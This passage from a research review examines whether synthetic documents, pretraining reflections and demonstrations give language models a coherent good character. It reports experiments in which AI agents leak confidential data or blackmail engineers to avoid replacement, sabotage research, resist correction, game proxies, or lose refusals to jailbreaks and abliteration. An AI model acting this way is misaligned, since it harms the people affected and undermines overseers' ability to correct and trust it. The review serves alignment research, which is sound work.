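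Practising some of the described behaviours also made the others rarer when Sheshadri and colleagues used supervised finetuning. The training method may be partly responsible, since DPO had the opposite effect on the grader's biases. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a version of Gemma 4 31B that could reason before answering, use of the held-out rules also rose, but it levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules climbed to over 70%. That model started from very low rates, so its results are only loosely comparable with those in the table.

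Syntax and tie-break rules are poor substitutes for character traits. Nobody could infer from a clerk's respect for skill requirements that it prefers crews with more deferrals, whereas a person's thrift and patience may have a common cause. A model that failed to connect arbitrary rules might therefore do better with values. The experiments give more reason to doubt that a model will adopt the whole of a described role after seeing part of it demonstrated.

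### Two reasons for liking the same cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different model spec. Both specs included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a preference for affordable and accessible things, and the other by a preference for things associated with American culture. They then finetuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed the cheese preferences but gave no reasons for them.

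The researchers tested the models on subjects the chats didn't cover. The affordability model consistently preferred cheaper items in areas like art, transport and fashion, while the America model supported more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats were identical, so only the documents could have caused the difference. The result held across four training runs.

Two further models received the documents and general instruction training but no chats about cheese. They generalised less than the models that also received the chats. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the documents supply the reason for the behaviour, and the demonstrations then teach the model to act on it. The chats never demonstrate a preference for affordable art, because they are only about cheese, but the documents do describe the general value behind it.

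There is a simpler explanation. Reading a great deal about the merits of affordable things might make a model favour them, whatever it later learns about cheese, and the cheese chats might have a small effect of their own. The combined model would then score highest just because it received both influences. Baines and colleagues propose a measure that can separate this from a real interaction. Let *T* be the strength of the value after training with (+) or without (−) the documents, *D*, and the cheese chats, *C*. The interaction is

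*I* = *T*(+*D*, +*C*) − *T*(−*D*, +*C*) − *T*(+*D*, −*C*) + *T*(−*D*, −*C*)

Suppose a model scores 0.40 without the documents or the chats, 0.55 with the documents alone, and 0.45 with the chats alone. If the two effects add up, it will score 0.60 with both, and *I* will be zero. A score of 0.70 would give an *I* of 0.10, meaning the chats raised the score more when combined with the documents than they did alone.

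Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models, although some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable. They obtained the following values of *I*. An asterisk marks those whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
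| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

Seven of the twelve estimated effects are reliably positive, one of them only marginally, and none is reliably negative. That is too many to dismiss as chance, but the pattern across models is erratic. For affordability, Mistral Nemo has the largest effect and Llama has none, while for America, Llama has the largest and Mistral Nemo has almost none. The intervals reflect a single training run for each model, so another run could change which models show the effect.

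The interaction can be positive even when the chats weaken a value. In OLMo, the cheese chats reduced pro-American sentiment in the model trained on the American documents. The interaction is positive only because the same chats reduced it even more in the model that wasn't trained on them. Here the documents seem to have limited the decline, rather than the chats bringing the value out.

The shipping experiment gave a much clearer result with larger models and more text. Baines and colleagues trained some models on documents about clerks who follow the charter and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained every model on the same 8,192 examples, in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the GLM-4.5-Air model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on the profit documents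 chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time. A control model followed the charter 37% of the time and chose the most profitable crew 55% of the time. An explanation in documents can therefore determine what a model learns from ambiguous behaviour.

Worked cases in the documents again mattered. In Gemma 3 12B, the charter documents raised the rate of following the charter from 22% to 65%, but a version without worked cases raised it only to 37%.

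The effect was also fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model trained on the charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time, compared with 5% for a control model given the same examples. The profit documents retained more of their influence. When 2% of the examples favored the charter instead, the model trained on the profit documents still chose profit 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control. Most of the other models they tested showed little or no resistance to contrary examples.

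The result is less surprising than the raw token counts suggest, because the 2% were the only examples that distinguished the two motives, and it was reasonable for the model to learn from them. Still, a strong prior belief about the clerk's character should have made the model treat a few odd examples as exceptions. In real post-training, a developer can rarely guarantee that fewer than 2% of examples conflict with the intended character.

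### From conversations to a company inbox

Li and colleagues also tested whether documents could improve a model's conduct in agent tasks. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers from the messages that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas to encourage the model to accept its own impermanence.

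The demonstrations were single-turn conversations in which the assistant reasoned and answered in line with the spec. Baines and colleagues later reran the test on the published models, and the table includes their measurements.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, remeasured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
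| Demonstrations | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents and demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The percentages are rates of harmful action, averaged over several scenarios. For Qwen2.5, the documents greatly reduced the rate, and Baines and colleagues found a similar reduction when they retrained the model themselves (6%, compared with 44% without documents). For Qwen3, most of the reduction came from the demonstrations, and in the second set of measurements the documents lowered the rate by only about three more percentage points. In both models, training on documents alone left the rate much higher than training on documents and demonstrations together.

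These results aren't evidence about undemonstrated traits, because the spec discusses self-preservation at length and the chats show the assistant acting on the spec. The model had not seen a long task with tools in which it had to notice the temptation for itself and accept a real loss. The experiment therefore shows that documents help a model apply a described and partly demonstrated value in a new format. It doesn't show whether a model that accepts replacement also has other virtues that the spec leaves out, since the researchers measured only one kind of misconduct.

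The advantage of the documents also depended on how many demonstrations the model received. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations for comparable performance. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations contained only answers, and about ten times fewer if they also contained the reasoning behind them. These figures exclude the documents, which also have to be written, though far more cheaply than good demonstrations.

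When trained on the largest set of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving, so the test could no longer separate them. A harder test might reveal a difference, or enough explicit reasoning in the demonstrations may teach a model everything the documents would have. Li and colleagues accept that their method might not add much to the extensive reasoning training that developers now use. Each of their figures for different amounts of data comes from a single training run.

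Contradictory demonstrations weakened the effect here too. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the answers with ones that opposed the spec. When 2% of the answers opposed it, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful action rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. At 20%, the model with the documents was back at 67%, its rate before any of this training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the answers opposed the spec. In these experiments, unlike most of the shipping ones, the documents gave real protection against small amounts of bad data.

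### Rules, reasons and more rules

If documents work by giving the model a character, they should work better when they explain why the character behaves as it does. Li and colleagues tested this with three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they required, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. For each spec, the researchers trained Qwen models on the same amount of text, made up of documents and demonstrations.

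Both additions reduced harmful behaviour in the email test. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found that some models reinterpreted a safety policy so that it seemed to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Qwen2.5 reasoning that misused a rule | Qwen3 reasoning that misused a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

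This is the best sign in these experiments that reasons do something a longer list of rules can't. A model that has learned only a rule's wording can interpret it to permit what the model was going to do anyway. Knowing the rule's purpose excludes most such interpretations, and one purpose can exclude bad interpretations of several rules. In that respect, a value works like the short character description that a persona requires.

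But subrules also helped, and that didn't require a persona. More subrules cover more situations, and some presumably resemble the situations in the test. Explanations might help in the same way, because an explanation of why a model shouldn't cling to its existence also implies what it should do when a company wants to replace it. To distinguish this effect from that of a persona, a researcher could explain the rules by a value and then test the value on conduct that none of the rules concern. For example, Pell's documents might justify thrift with money by respect for other people's effort, and the test might be whether Pell wastes a colleague's time.

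### Traits that nobody described

All of the document experiments so far included the tested value in the documents. The bird-name experiment of Betley and colleagues left out what it tested, although it used finetuning examples instead of documents. The model's outdated count of American states must come from an inference about the speaker or the period, so it is evidence about unmentioned traits, unlike the cheese preferences.

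However, the model generalized knowledge of a period, which need not involve a character with values. It may have shifted towards the kind of text where old bird names usually appear, and where a smaller number of states is the normal answer. The model also knew the period from pretraining, just as the models of Berczi and colleagues already knew about Hitler. Pell is new, so these experiments don't show whether a model could fill in the missing parts of Pell's character.

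An adopted identity can also be shallow. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that finetuning on a character changed little in what the model internally treated as true. Emergent misalignment caused a broader change, which extended well beyond the subject of the harmful training data. Open character training fell in between, and in the larger of the models tested it began to produce something more like a worldview. A model that answers as a Victorian may therefore be playing a part, or it may have changed what it treats as true, and we couldn't tell which from its answers alone.

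How far a trait spreads also varies with the trait. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and measured how often the same fault appeared in others. These are demonstrated traits, so they are an easier case than anything Pell's documents would have to achieve. Let *p* be the rate in the training subject and *q* the rate in a new one. Across models and training settings, the results lay close to the line

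Φ⁻¹(*q*) = α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that straight lines fit better. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 50% of the time. Reducing the first rate to 50% would reduce the second to 31%.

Sycophancy appeared in new subjects about as often as in the training subject. Unsafe advice usually spread less, and how much it spread depended on the subjects. The sycophancy result is consistent with full adoption of a new character, but also with a broad habit of flattery. The experiment cannot distinguish between them because it tracked one trait at a time.

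Mukherjee and colleagues also changed how far unsafe behaviour spread by choosing which layers of the network to train. For the spread from medical advice to home repairs, β was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Once models had learned the unsafe medical answers well, those with only the last layers trained gave fewer unsafe answers on other subjects at the same rate of unsafe medical answers. Two models trained on the same data can therefore behave alike on the training subject and differ elsewhere. A developer can't tell from Pell's thrift with washing machines whether it has learned something broad or narrow.

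Which unmentioned traits a model adopts seems to depend heavily on associations it learned in pretraining, and synthetic documents may not easily change those associations. Jose and Stastny found that such documents could predictably steer later learning when they introduced a new association, but had weak and unpredictable effects when they had to override an existing one, such as the link between cheating on tasks and being generally bad. So a developer could probably teach a model that Pell's thrift comes from respect for other people's work, but would find it harder to undo a link between thrift and stinginess from pretraining.

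## Installing a persona during pretraining

If synthetic documents have trouble undoing associations from pretraining, a developer could change pretraining. Pell's developer would train a model from scratch and include text about Pell from the beginning. The hypothesis is that values present from the start organise a model's behaviour more deeply than values added late.

Minder and colleagues cite evidence that training is path-dependent, meaning that what a network learns early can have lasting effects on what it learns later. Pretraining also covers far more kinds of text than post-training, which makes it harder for the model to tie a value to a single cue. And if the persona selection model is right that post-training mostly selects among characters the model already knows, the intended character needs to be one of them. But networks can also be biased towards what they learned most recently,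 so a small amount of synthetic data at the end of the run might have more effect than a large amount spread throughout it.

### Pretraining on text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their training data about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion more in midtraining. One model received this text unaltered, and another received it with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AIs in high-stakes situations took the aligned action, and in the other's they took the misaligned one.

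The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. On the main set of questions, the unaltered model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time. Filtering lowered this to 31%, the misaligned documents raised it to 51%, and the aligned documents lowered it to 9%.

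The documents were very close to the test. Tice and colleagues wrote the questions first, then generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question in the main set, showing AIs in similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on an AI safety textbook. The aligned documents lowered the misaligned rate on those questions too, from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same family of risks, so a model could do well on both just by habitually choosing the responsible-sounding option.

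Material further from the test worked much less well. For one set of stories, Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a steadfast AI companion. A model that had inferred a character from these stories should have expected the companion to behave well when designing its successor, but the stories helped far less than the targeted documents. They think the targeted documents may have worked better mainly because they resembled the test. They also note that many of the stories' tokens go to plot and scenery, and that a model this small may be unable to generalise that far.

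The aligned documents also had little effect on broad personality traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. They did lower scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference.

To study timing, the researchers trained additional models whose training data included the documents only during midtraining, or only during a billion extra tokens of training at the end. Their training used about a tenth as much synthetic text as that of the models given the documents throughout. All the models then went through the same post-training (supervised finetuning and direct preference optimisation). The table shows the rate of misaligned answers on the main set. For the figures after post-training, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

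| Synthetic documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned, at the very end | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned, at the very end | 74% | 43% |

Before post-training, the documents had more effect the later they came. After post-training, aligned documents worked equally well whether the model read them throughout training or only at the very end, even though the model that read them at the end saw far fewer. Surprisingly, a model that read misaligned documents throughout training ended up less misaligned than one that read none. Early exposure to misaligned AIs therefore did not give the model deep misaligned values, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues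 suggest that early familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

The effect of the aligned documents survived a further 728 million tokens of training on multiple-choice questions and Python code, but it did not protect against emergent misalignment. When the researchers finetuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on aligned documents. A deeply rooted good character would presumably resist this at least a little. OpenAI has since tested the same documents on a larger scale.

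### First-person reflections in ordinary documents

Tice and colleagues' documents describe AIs in general. Minder and colleagues instead tried to give the model one particular character during pretraining, by including that character's comments on the training text.

They started with 500 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text and a constitution of 35 articles, on subjects such as privacy, manipulation, animal welfare and the rule of law. They selected every document that a classifier had marked as harmful, plus an equal amount of other text, for a total of 51.4 million documents, or about 10% of the corpus. For each one, a generator model read the constitution and the document up to a random point, then wrote a short reflection in the first person, citing any relevant articles by number. If the document was harmless, the reflection was a single short sentence. The reflections averaged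 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training text.

If Pell's developer used this method, an advertisement for luxury kitchens might be interrupted by a sentence in which Pell wonders whether new paint would be enough. The advertisement would then continue as if the reflection weren't there, because the researchers prevented the model from using a reflection to predict the rest of the document. Each reflection follows a special marker, which later introduces the assistant's answers in chat.

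A reflection falls between a description and a demonstration. The character only comments, with no user present, but it speaks in its own voice and applies its own values. The first-person voice seems to matter, because in smaller models, third-person reflections and plain summaries of the documents both produced constitution scores close to those of a model with no reflections. The results that follow are therefore weak evidence about what Pell's developer could achieve with articles that only describe Pell.

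Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters:

- an ordinary model, without reflections
- a filtered model, which learned nothing from the harmful documents
- an early model, with reflections throughout pretraining
- a late model, with the same reflections in midtraining only
- a combined model, which met the reflections at both stages

All five models then had the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations. The same generator wrote the assistant's answers, again with access to the constitution and with citations. Even the ordinary model was therefore trained directly on the constitution, so any advantage of the early model is in addition to the effect of that training.

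### Following the constitution

Each of the first test's 678 questions offers four courses of action, and only one complies with the constitution. In one question, a town wants more households to compost their food scraps. It could enrol everyone automatically, hand out free caddies before asking for a pledge, shame the households that haven't joined, or publish the figures and let people decide. Only the last complies with the constitution's article against manipulation. The model doesn't see the constitution during the test.

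The early model chose correctly 66.7% of the time and the ordinary model 55.2%. On the 217 hardest questions, the early model scored about 18 percentage points higher than the ordinary model and about 14 higher than the late model. The late reflections had very little effect here.

Larger models scored over 90% without being trained on this constitution or shown it. The test therefore partly measures general moral judgement, and it can't distinguish the character this constitution describes from the stereotype of a good AI.

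### Unseen dilemmas and value rankings

The second test used dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas, an existing benchmark that was not used in training. In one, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug were fabricated. It can report the fabrication, or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. Many dilemmas have an option labeled with a risk, such as deception or power-seeking. Minder and colleagues audited these labels and judged only 43% correct, so they used only the dilemmas whose labels they judged correct. The models ranked in the same order with the original labels.

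The early model chose risky actions about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the late one. The late model was no better than the ordinary one.

Each choice also favours some values over others, so the researchers could rank 16 values for each model. The early and combined models ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The other three ranked learning and creativity highest, although the constitution mentions neither. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 judge which values the constitution favours, which gave an order for 80 pairs of values. The rankings from the two models with early reflections matched this order for 75% and 65% of the pairs, and the rankings from the other three matched it for 28% to 32%. Guessing would match 50%. With only 16 values, no single model's figure differs reliably from chance, but the gap between the two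 groups is large.

This is closer to a persona than anything Tice and colleagues found, because several values shifted together in situations unlike the training text. However, the constitution describes most of these values. It has articles on privacy, respect, justice and equal treatment, which all appear among the 16 values under the same or similar names. It also covers deception and the concentration of power, where the early model's advantage was among the largest. The early model also had a large advantage on proxy gaming, which means meeting a measured target while defeating its purpose. Proxy gaming comes closest to being a trait that improved without being mentioned, though it is closely related to dishonesty.

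The constitution has no article on whether an AI should accept correction from humans, so resistance to correction is a better test of an unmentioned trait. Here the result was the opposite, and the ordinary model was the least likely to resist. This could be noise, since some of the risk categories are small. Alternatively, a model trained on millions of reflections in favour of autonomy and against concentrated power might generalise to a character that does not readily accept being changed. That would be good evidence of a coherent persona, though the resistance would be a problem for the developer.

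### Early and late insertion

The advantage of early reflections grew with scale on some tests. Minder and colleagues also trained smaller versions of all five models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. On risky choices, the early model's lead over the late one rose from about 4 points in the smaller models to 19 in the larger ones. On the hardest constitution questions, the lead rose from about 7 points to 14, but on the full set of questions it stayed about the same. All five smaller models ranked the 16 values similarly, with learning and creativity near the top.

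This is encouraging for the hypothesis, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger models were also trained on more text, so we can't tell whether model size or the amount of text mattered.

The comparison between early and late training also doesn't fully isolate timing. The researchers matched the text that the two models learned to predict, but the late model was trained on the reflections in a concentrated final stage, with nearly three times as many training steps as the stage it replaced. In that stage's annotated documents, it learned to predict only the reflections. A similar method did badly in the smaller models. When the researchers trained an early model on the reflections in harmful documents but not on the documents themselves, its constitution score was close to the ordinary model's. The late model, by contrast, had learned those documents earlier in its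 training. Still, part of its disadvantage may come from how it was trained on the reflections rather than when.

The combined model provides further evidence that early reflections matter, because the late reflections apparently depended on them. Before post-training, its midtraining lowered the rate of risky choices from 67% to 57%, but the same midtraining had little effect on a model without early reflections.

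Tice and colleagues found that late insertion was as good as early insertion, or nearly so, which seems to contradict this. The difference might depend on how closely the test resembles the training text. Their documents described situations much like those in the test, and a model can learn such material quickly at the end of training. The drug trial is very different from a comment on a web page, and a value may need broad early exposure to carry over from one to the other. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments also differ in their texts, models and post-training.

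Even in the experiment by Minder and colleagues, late insertion was enough for one purpose, resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. All the models with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the ordinary model, and the late model did at least as well as the early one at both sizes.

### Persona binding

The early model's advantage was very small when pretraining ended. It scored 52.1% on the constitution questions, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On risky choices, the gap was 2.8 points. Post-training, which was identical for both models, widened these gaps to 11.5 and 18.2 points, respectively.

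Minder and colleagues explain this by persona binding, in which post-training attaches the assistant to a persona the model already learned in pretraining. The pretrained model can imitate many speakers, including the author of the reflections. If the assistant in the post-training conversations resembles that author, the model can reuse the whole character. Otherwise, it builds the assistant from other speakers, and the reflections have little effect.

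To test this, the researchers replaced the assistant's answers in post-training with the original answers from the public datasets that had supplied the prompts. The original answers weren't written in the persona's voice. The early model then lost its special advantage on the dilemmas. Switching to answers in the persona's voice reduced risky choices much more in the early model than in the ordinary one. Baines and colleagues calculated the same kind of interaction for documents and cheese chats. Here it was large for risky choices but much smaller for the constitution questions and jailbreaks. Matching the special marker that introduces the assistant made little difference.

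A short round of generic chat training could therefore leave the Pell character unused. The model would retain what it learned about how Pell thinks, but the assistant would have a different persona.

The early model's advantage may instead come from familiarity with the style of the data. The same generator produced the reflections and the matching answers, from the same constitution and in a similar style. A model that has already seen millions of such passages has a head start in learning from more of them, whether or not it represents their author as a character. To test this, researchers could pretrain a model on reflections in the same style but with different values, then give it the same post-training. If it did as well on the dilemmas as the early model, the benefit would come from familiarity with the style. If it did worse, the values in the reflections must have mattered.

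### A cited article as a value or a memory

In another experiment, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, repeating this separately for five articles. They then gave the finished model requests to which that article was relevant. The early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, and cited four of the five at least some of the time. The ordinary model never cited the missing article.

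The ordinary model's zero isn't very informative. A citation is a number in square brackets, and a model that has never seen article 3.4 can't cite it, even if it strongly opposes manipulation. The early model's 21% doesn't show that it holds the values it cites, either. The generator's instructions linked particular subjects to particular articles, such as slurs to 2.3 and physical violence to 2.1, so a model that had learned these links could produce the right number just by recognising the subject.

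The result does show that something learned from comments on web pages can appear in answers to users even when no conversation demonstrated it, as we would expect from persona binding. But the transfer was weak, since removing the demonstrations also removed about four fifths of the usual citations. If the persona had transferred as a whole, training on the other 34 articles should have taught the model most of the missing one too.

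Leaving an article out and then looking at the model's choices would be more informative. The constitution test has questions on all 35 articles, so the researchers could remove the conversations about manipulation and see whether the early model still rejects the shaming campaign for composting. We would have no particular reason to expect that from a model that had only memorized the article's number.

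### Refusals broke more easily than value choices

Minder and colleagues also stress-tested the trained models by replacing the familiar chat format with a plain script of five factual questions and answers, followed by the test question. All the models became much easier to jailbreak, and those with reflections lost the most resistance. Their choices on constitution questions and dilemmas hardly changed.

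Next they used abliteration, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and removes it from the weights. This also destroyed the refusals. It weakened the value choices too, but the early and combined models still scored higher than the others on both tests.

Ordinary further training had a similar effect. After 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the models complied with 20% to 60% of plain harmful requests, up from about 2%. Early reflections did not clearly protect against this. The value choices also got worse in every model, but the early and combined models still did better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training largely prevented both kinds of damage.

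The researchers conclude that values sit deeper in the model than refusals. If so, a model could stop refusing harmful requests and still have much the same preferences, and developers would learn little about one by testing the other. In this report's terms, refusal looks like a disposition tied to its own cues, including the chat format.

Abliteration is a poor way to compare the two, though, because it was designed to find and remove refusals. Nobody searched for an equivalent direction for honesty or justice, and removing one might have damaged the value choices just as much. The change of format is a fairer comparison because it targeted neither, but the two measurements still differ. A model counted as robust only if it wrote a safe answer five times in a row to someone trying to trick it, whereas it only had to lean towards one of the listed options to show its values.

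### What a forced choice can measure

The small models couldn't be tested in the usual way, by asking them to answer each constitution question with a letter, because they picked the first option about 95% of the time regardless of its content. The researchers instead showed each question four times with the options in rotated positions, added up the log-probabilities the model gave each option, and counted the option with the highest total as the model's choice. This removes the preference for the first position, and the results agreed well with ordinary written answers on a larger model.

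However, the method ignores how strong a preference is. Suppose a model gives the safe action a probability of 51% in every two-option dilemma. It would get a perfect score, but if it sampled its actions from those probabilities, it would take the risky one almost half the time. Minder and colleagues used log-probabilities partly because their models often hedged or refused when they could answer freely. The early model's 18-point lead therefore reflects which options the models favor, and their behavior in real conversations might differ less. Tice and colleagues also relied on choices between two stated options, and they acknowledge that their models can't handle long tasks with tools.

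Training on chemistry made the measurement even harder because it left the models barely able to answer with a letter. The researchers had to start the answer for them and score how they continued it.

Cost also limits both experiments. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from scratch, and they couldn't afford to repeat runs. Minder and colleagues also base their main comparisons on one run per version, and their confidence intervals don't cover differences between runs.

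Neither experiment included reinforcement learning, which developers now use on a very large scale. Minder and colleagues say it is an open problem whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning. Their results give some reason for concern, since a change in the style of the post-training answers was enough to remove most of the early model's advantage on the dilemmas.

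## Whether the character holds in agent tasks and after reinforcement learning

Pell's overnight job is an agent task, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, often with no user to talk to. Pell would also go through a lot of reinforcement learning first. Anthropic reports that values it taught through documents carried over to agent tasks and persisted after reinforcement learning. OpenAI found hardly any benefit from documents about well-behaved AIs. In another test, models with very recognisable characters in chat lost much of that character when they wrote emails as agents.

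### Near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional agent tasks, where the models could achieve a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They concluded that safety training based on chats had mostly failed to cover such behaviour, rather than that post-training had accidentally rewarded it. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories.

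They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the tests, keeping only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced the average rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses contained more reasoning about the ethics of the situation. In one, an agent facing an unfair performance comparison points out that altering the data would be falsification and decides to object openly. Training on the best set of these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

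The assistant behaves well in both sets, so the model learned surprisingly little from good behaviour alone. The reasoning probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the instructions for the best set also told the assistant to leave final decisions to humans.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The researchers then generated chats in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the approval process. Claude declines to name a threshold, but suggests that the system could take easily reversible steps by itself while people approve the riskier ones.

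Training on three million tokens of such advice gave a misalignment rate of about 1% on the agent tests, the same as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The advice also improved the results of a broader automated audit, which the near-copies had not. The low misalignment rate depended on the quality of the advice. It was 19% when the researchers skipped the last step of the procedure, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

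This is one of the better signs of a coherent character in agent tasks. If Pell has one character and tells a shopkeeper to own up to overcharging a customer, it would also report its own mistake during an overnight agent task. If advising and acting were separate habits, they might not match, just as many people give better advice than they follow. However, the advice demonstrates the relevant values, so training on it still teaches them directly, in a new format. All three agent tests also concern harming someone to achieve a goal, so a model with a single broad habit of considering the ethics before acting would pass them, even if it had none of the constitution's other traits.

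### The constitution and the stories

Kutasov and colleagues took a more indirect approach with documents that describe Claude's character in detail. They hoped that later training on some of its characteristics would then bring out the rest. They compare this to the experiment on a grader's flaws, where training on some of the described biases made others more common. As with those biases, the approach could also succeed because the model associates the behaviours only through the documents that describe them together.

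Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The constitution doesn't directly mention the test scenarios, and the researchers attribute the improvement entirely to generalisation. This result is evidence that a model can apply values described in documents to a situation that its training didn't demonstrate, but not that the model acquired values the documents left out.

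The most effective documents either imitated ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report. Some documents instead stated outright that AIs which follow the constitution in one respect also follow it in others. This was apparently not the most effective approach, although it seems an obvious one if a model learns a character from correlations between traits.

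The researchers also wrote roughly 12,000 stories in which an AI shows good "mental health". It sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator describes what it thinks and feels. Adding these stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary conversations, so their effect on blackmail seems to come from a broader character. But the researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked. A control set of stories without that content would help to settle this.

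A model could also learn to recite the constitution without adopting its values. To check, the researchers compared many models trained on different mixtures of documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had absorbed the content to some extent.

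The correlation between factual recall and lower blackmail rates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models were trained on different amounts of text. More documents could improve recall and reduce blackmail separately. Comparing models trained on the same amount of text would be more informative. The researchers also report that reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving the open-ended scores.

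### The effect of the AI's name

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, though it misbehaved fairly often as Claude too. Kutasov and colleagues think the other names detached the model from the character that safety training had shaped, so it acted like an AI in a story.

This matters because companies often rename the models they build products on. If a travel agency deploys Pell as "Marlow", the developer would want Marlow to be just as candid, since a new name is no reason for an honest character to become dishonest.

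The result could mean that the model has a well-behaved Claude persona and a less scrupulous persona for other AIs. It could also mean that good behaviour is a habit that the name helps trigger. To distinguish these, researchers could measure a range of traits under each name. If Marlow is less candid, less patient and less frugal than Pell, and a short description captures these differences, the name probably selects a different persona. If only some traits change, with no evident connection between them, separate habits are more likely.

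*Story Imprinting* reports both patterns, though it changed the assistant's role instead of its name. When a system prompt made the assistant sarcastic, it showed the habits of the sarcastic characters in its training stories more than those of the helpful ones. Prompts that made it a saboteur or a peer mostly suppressed the helpful characters' habits. A new role can therefore remove learned traits without giving the assistant another complete character.

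Training on the constitution did not make the model fully identify with Claude. The model answered differently when asked what it thought than when asked what Claude thought, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Stories about other AIs may avoid this problem by improving the model's expectations of AIs in general. In one experiment, just 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow the constitution significantly reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests. If the researchers' explanation is right, the stories should also have reduced the effect of naming Claude in the question, but the researchers don't report whether this happened.

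### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI used the aligned and misaligned documents from Tice and colleagues to test the idea of improving a model's expectations of AIs. It trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens). A second copy was trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither set. All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

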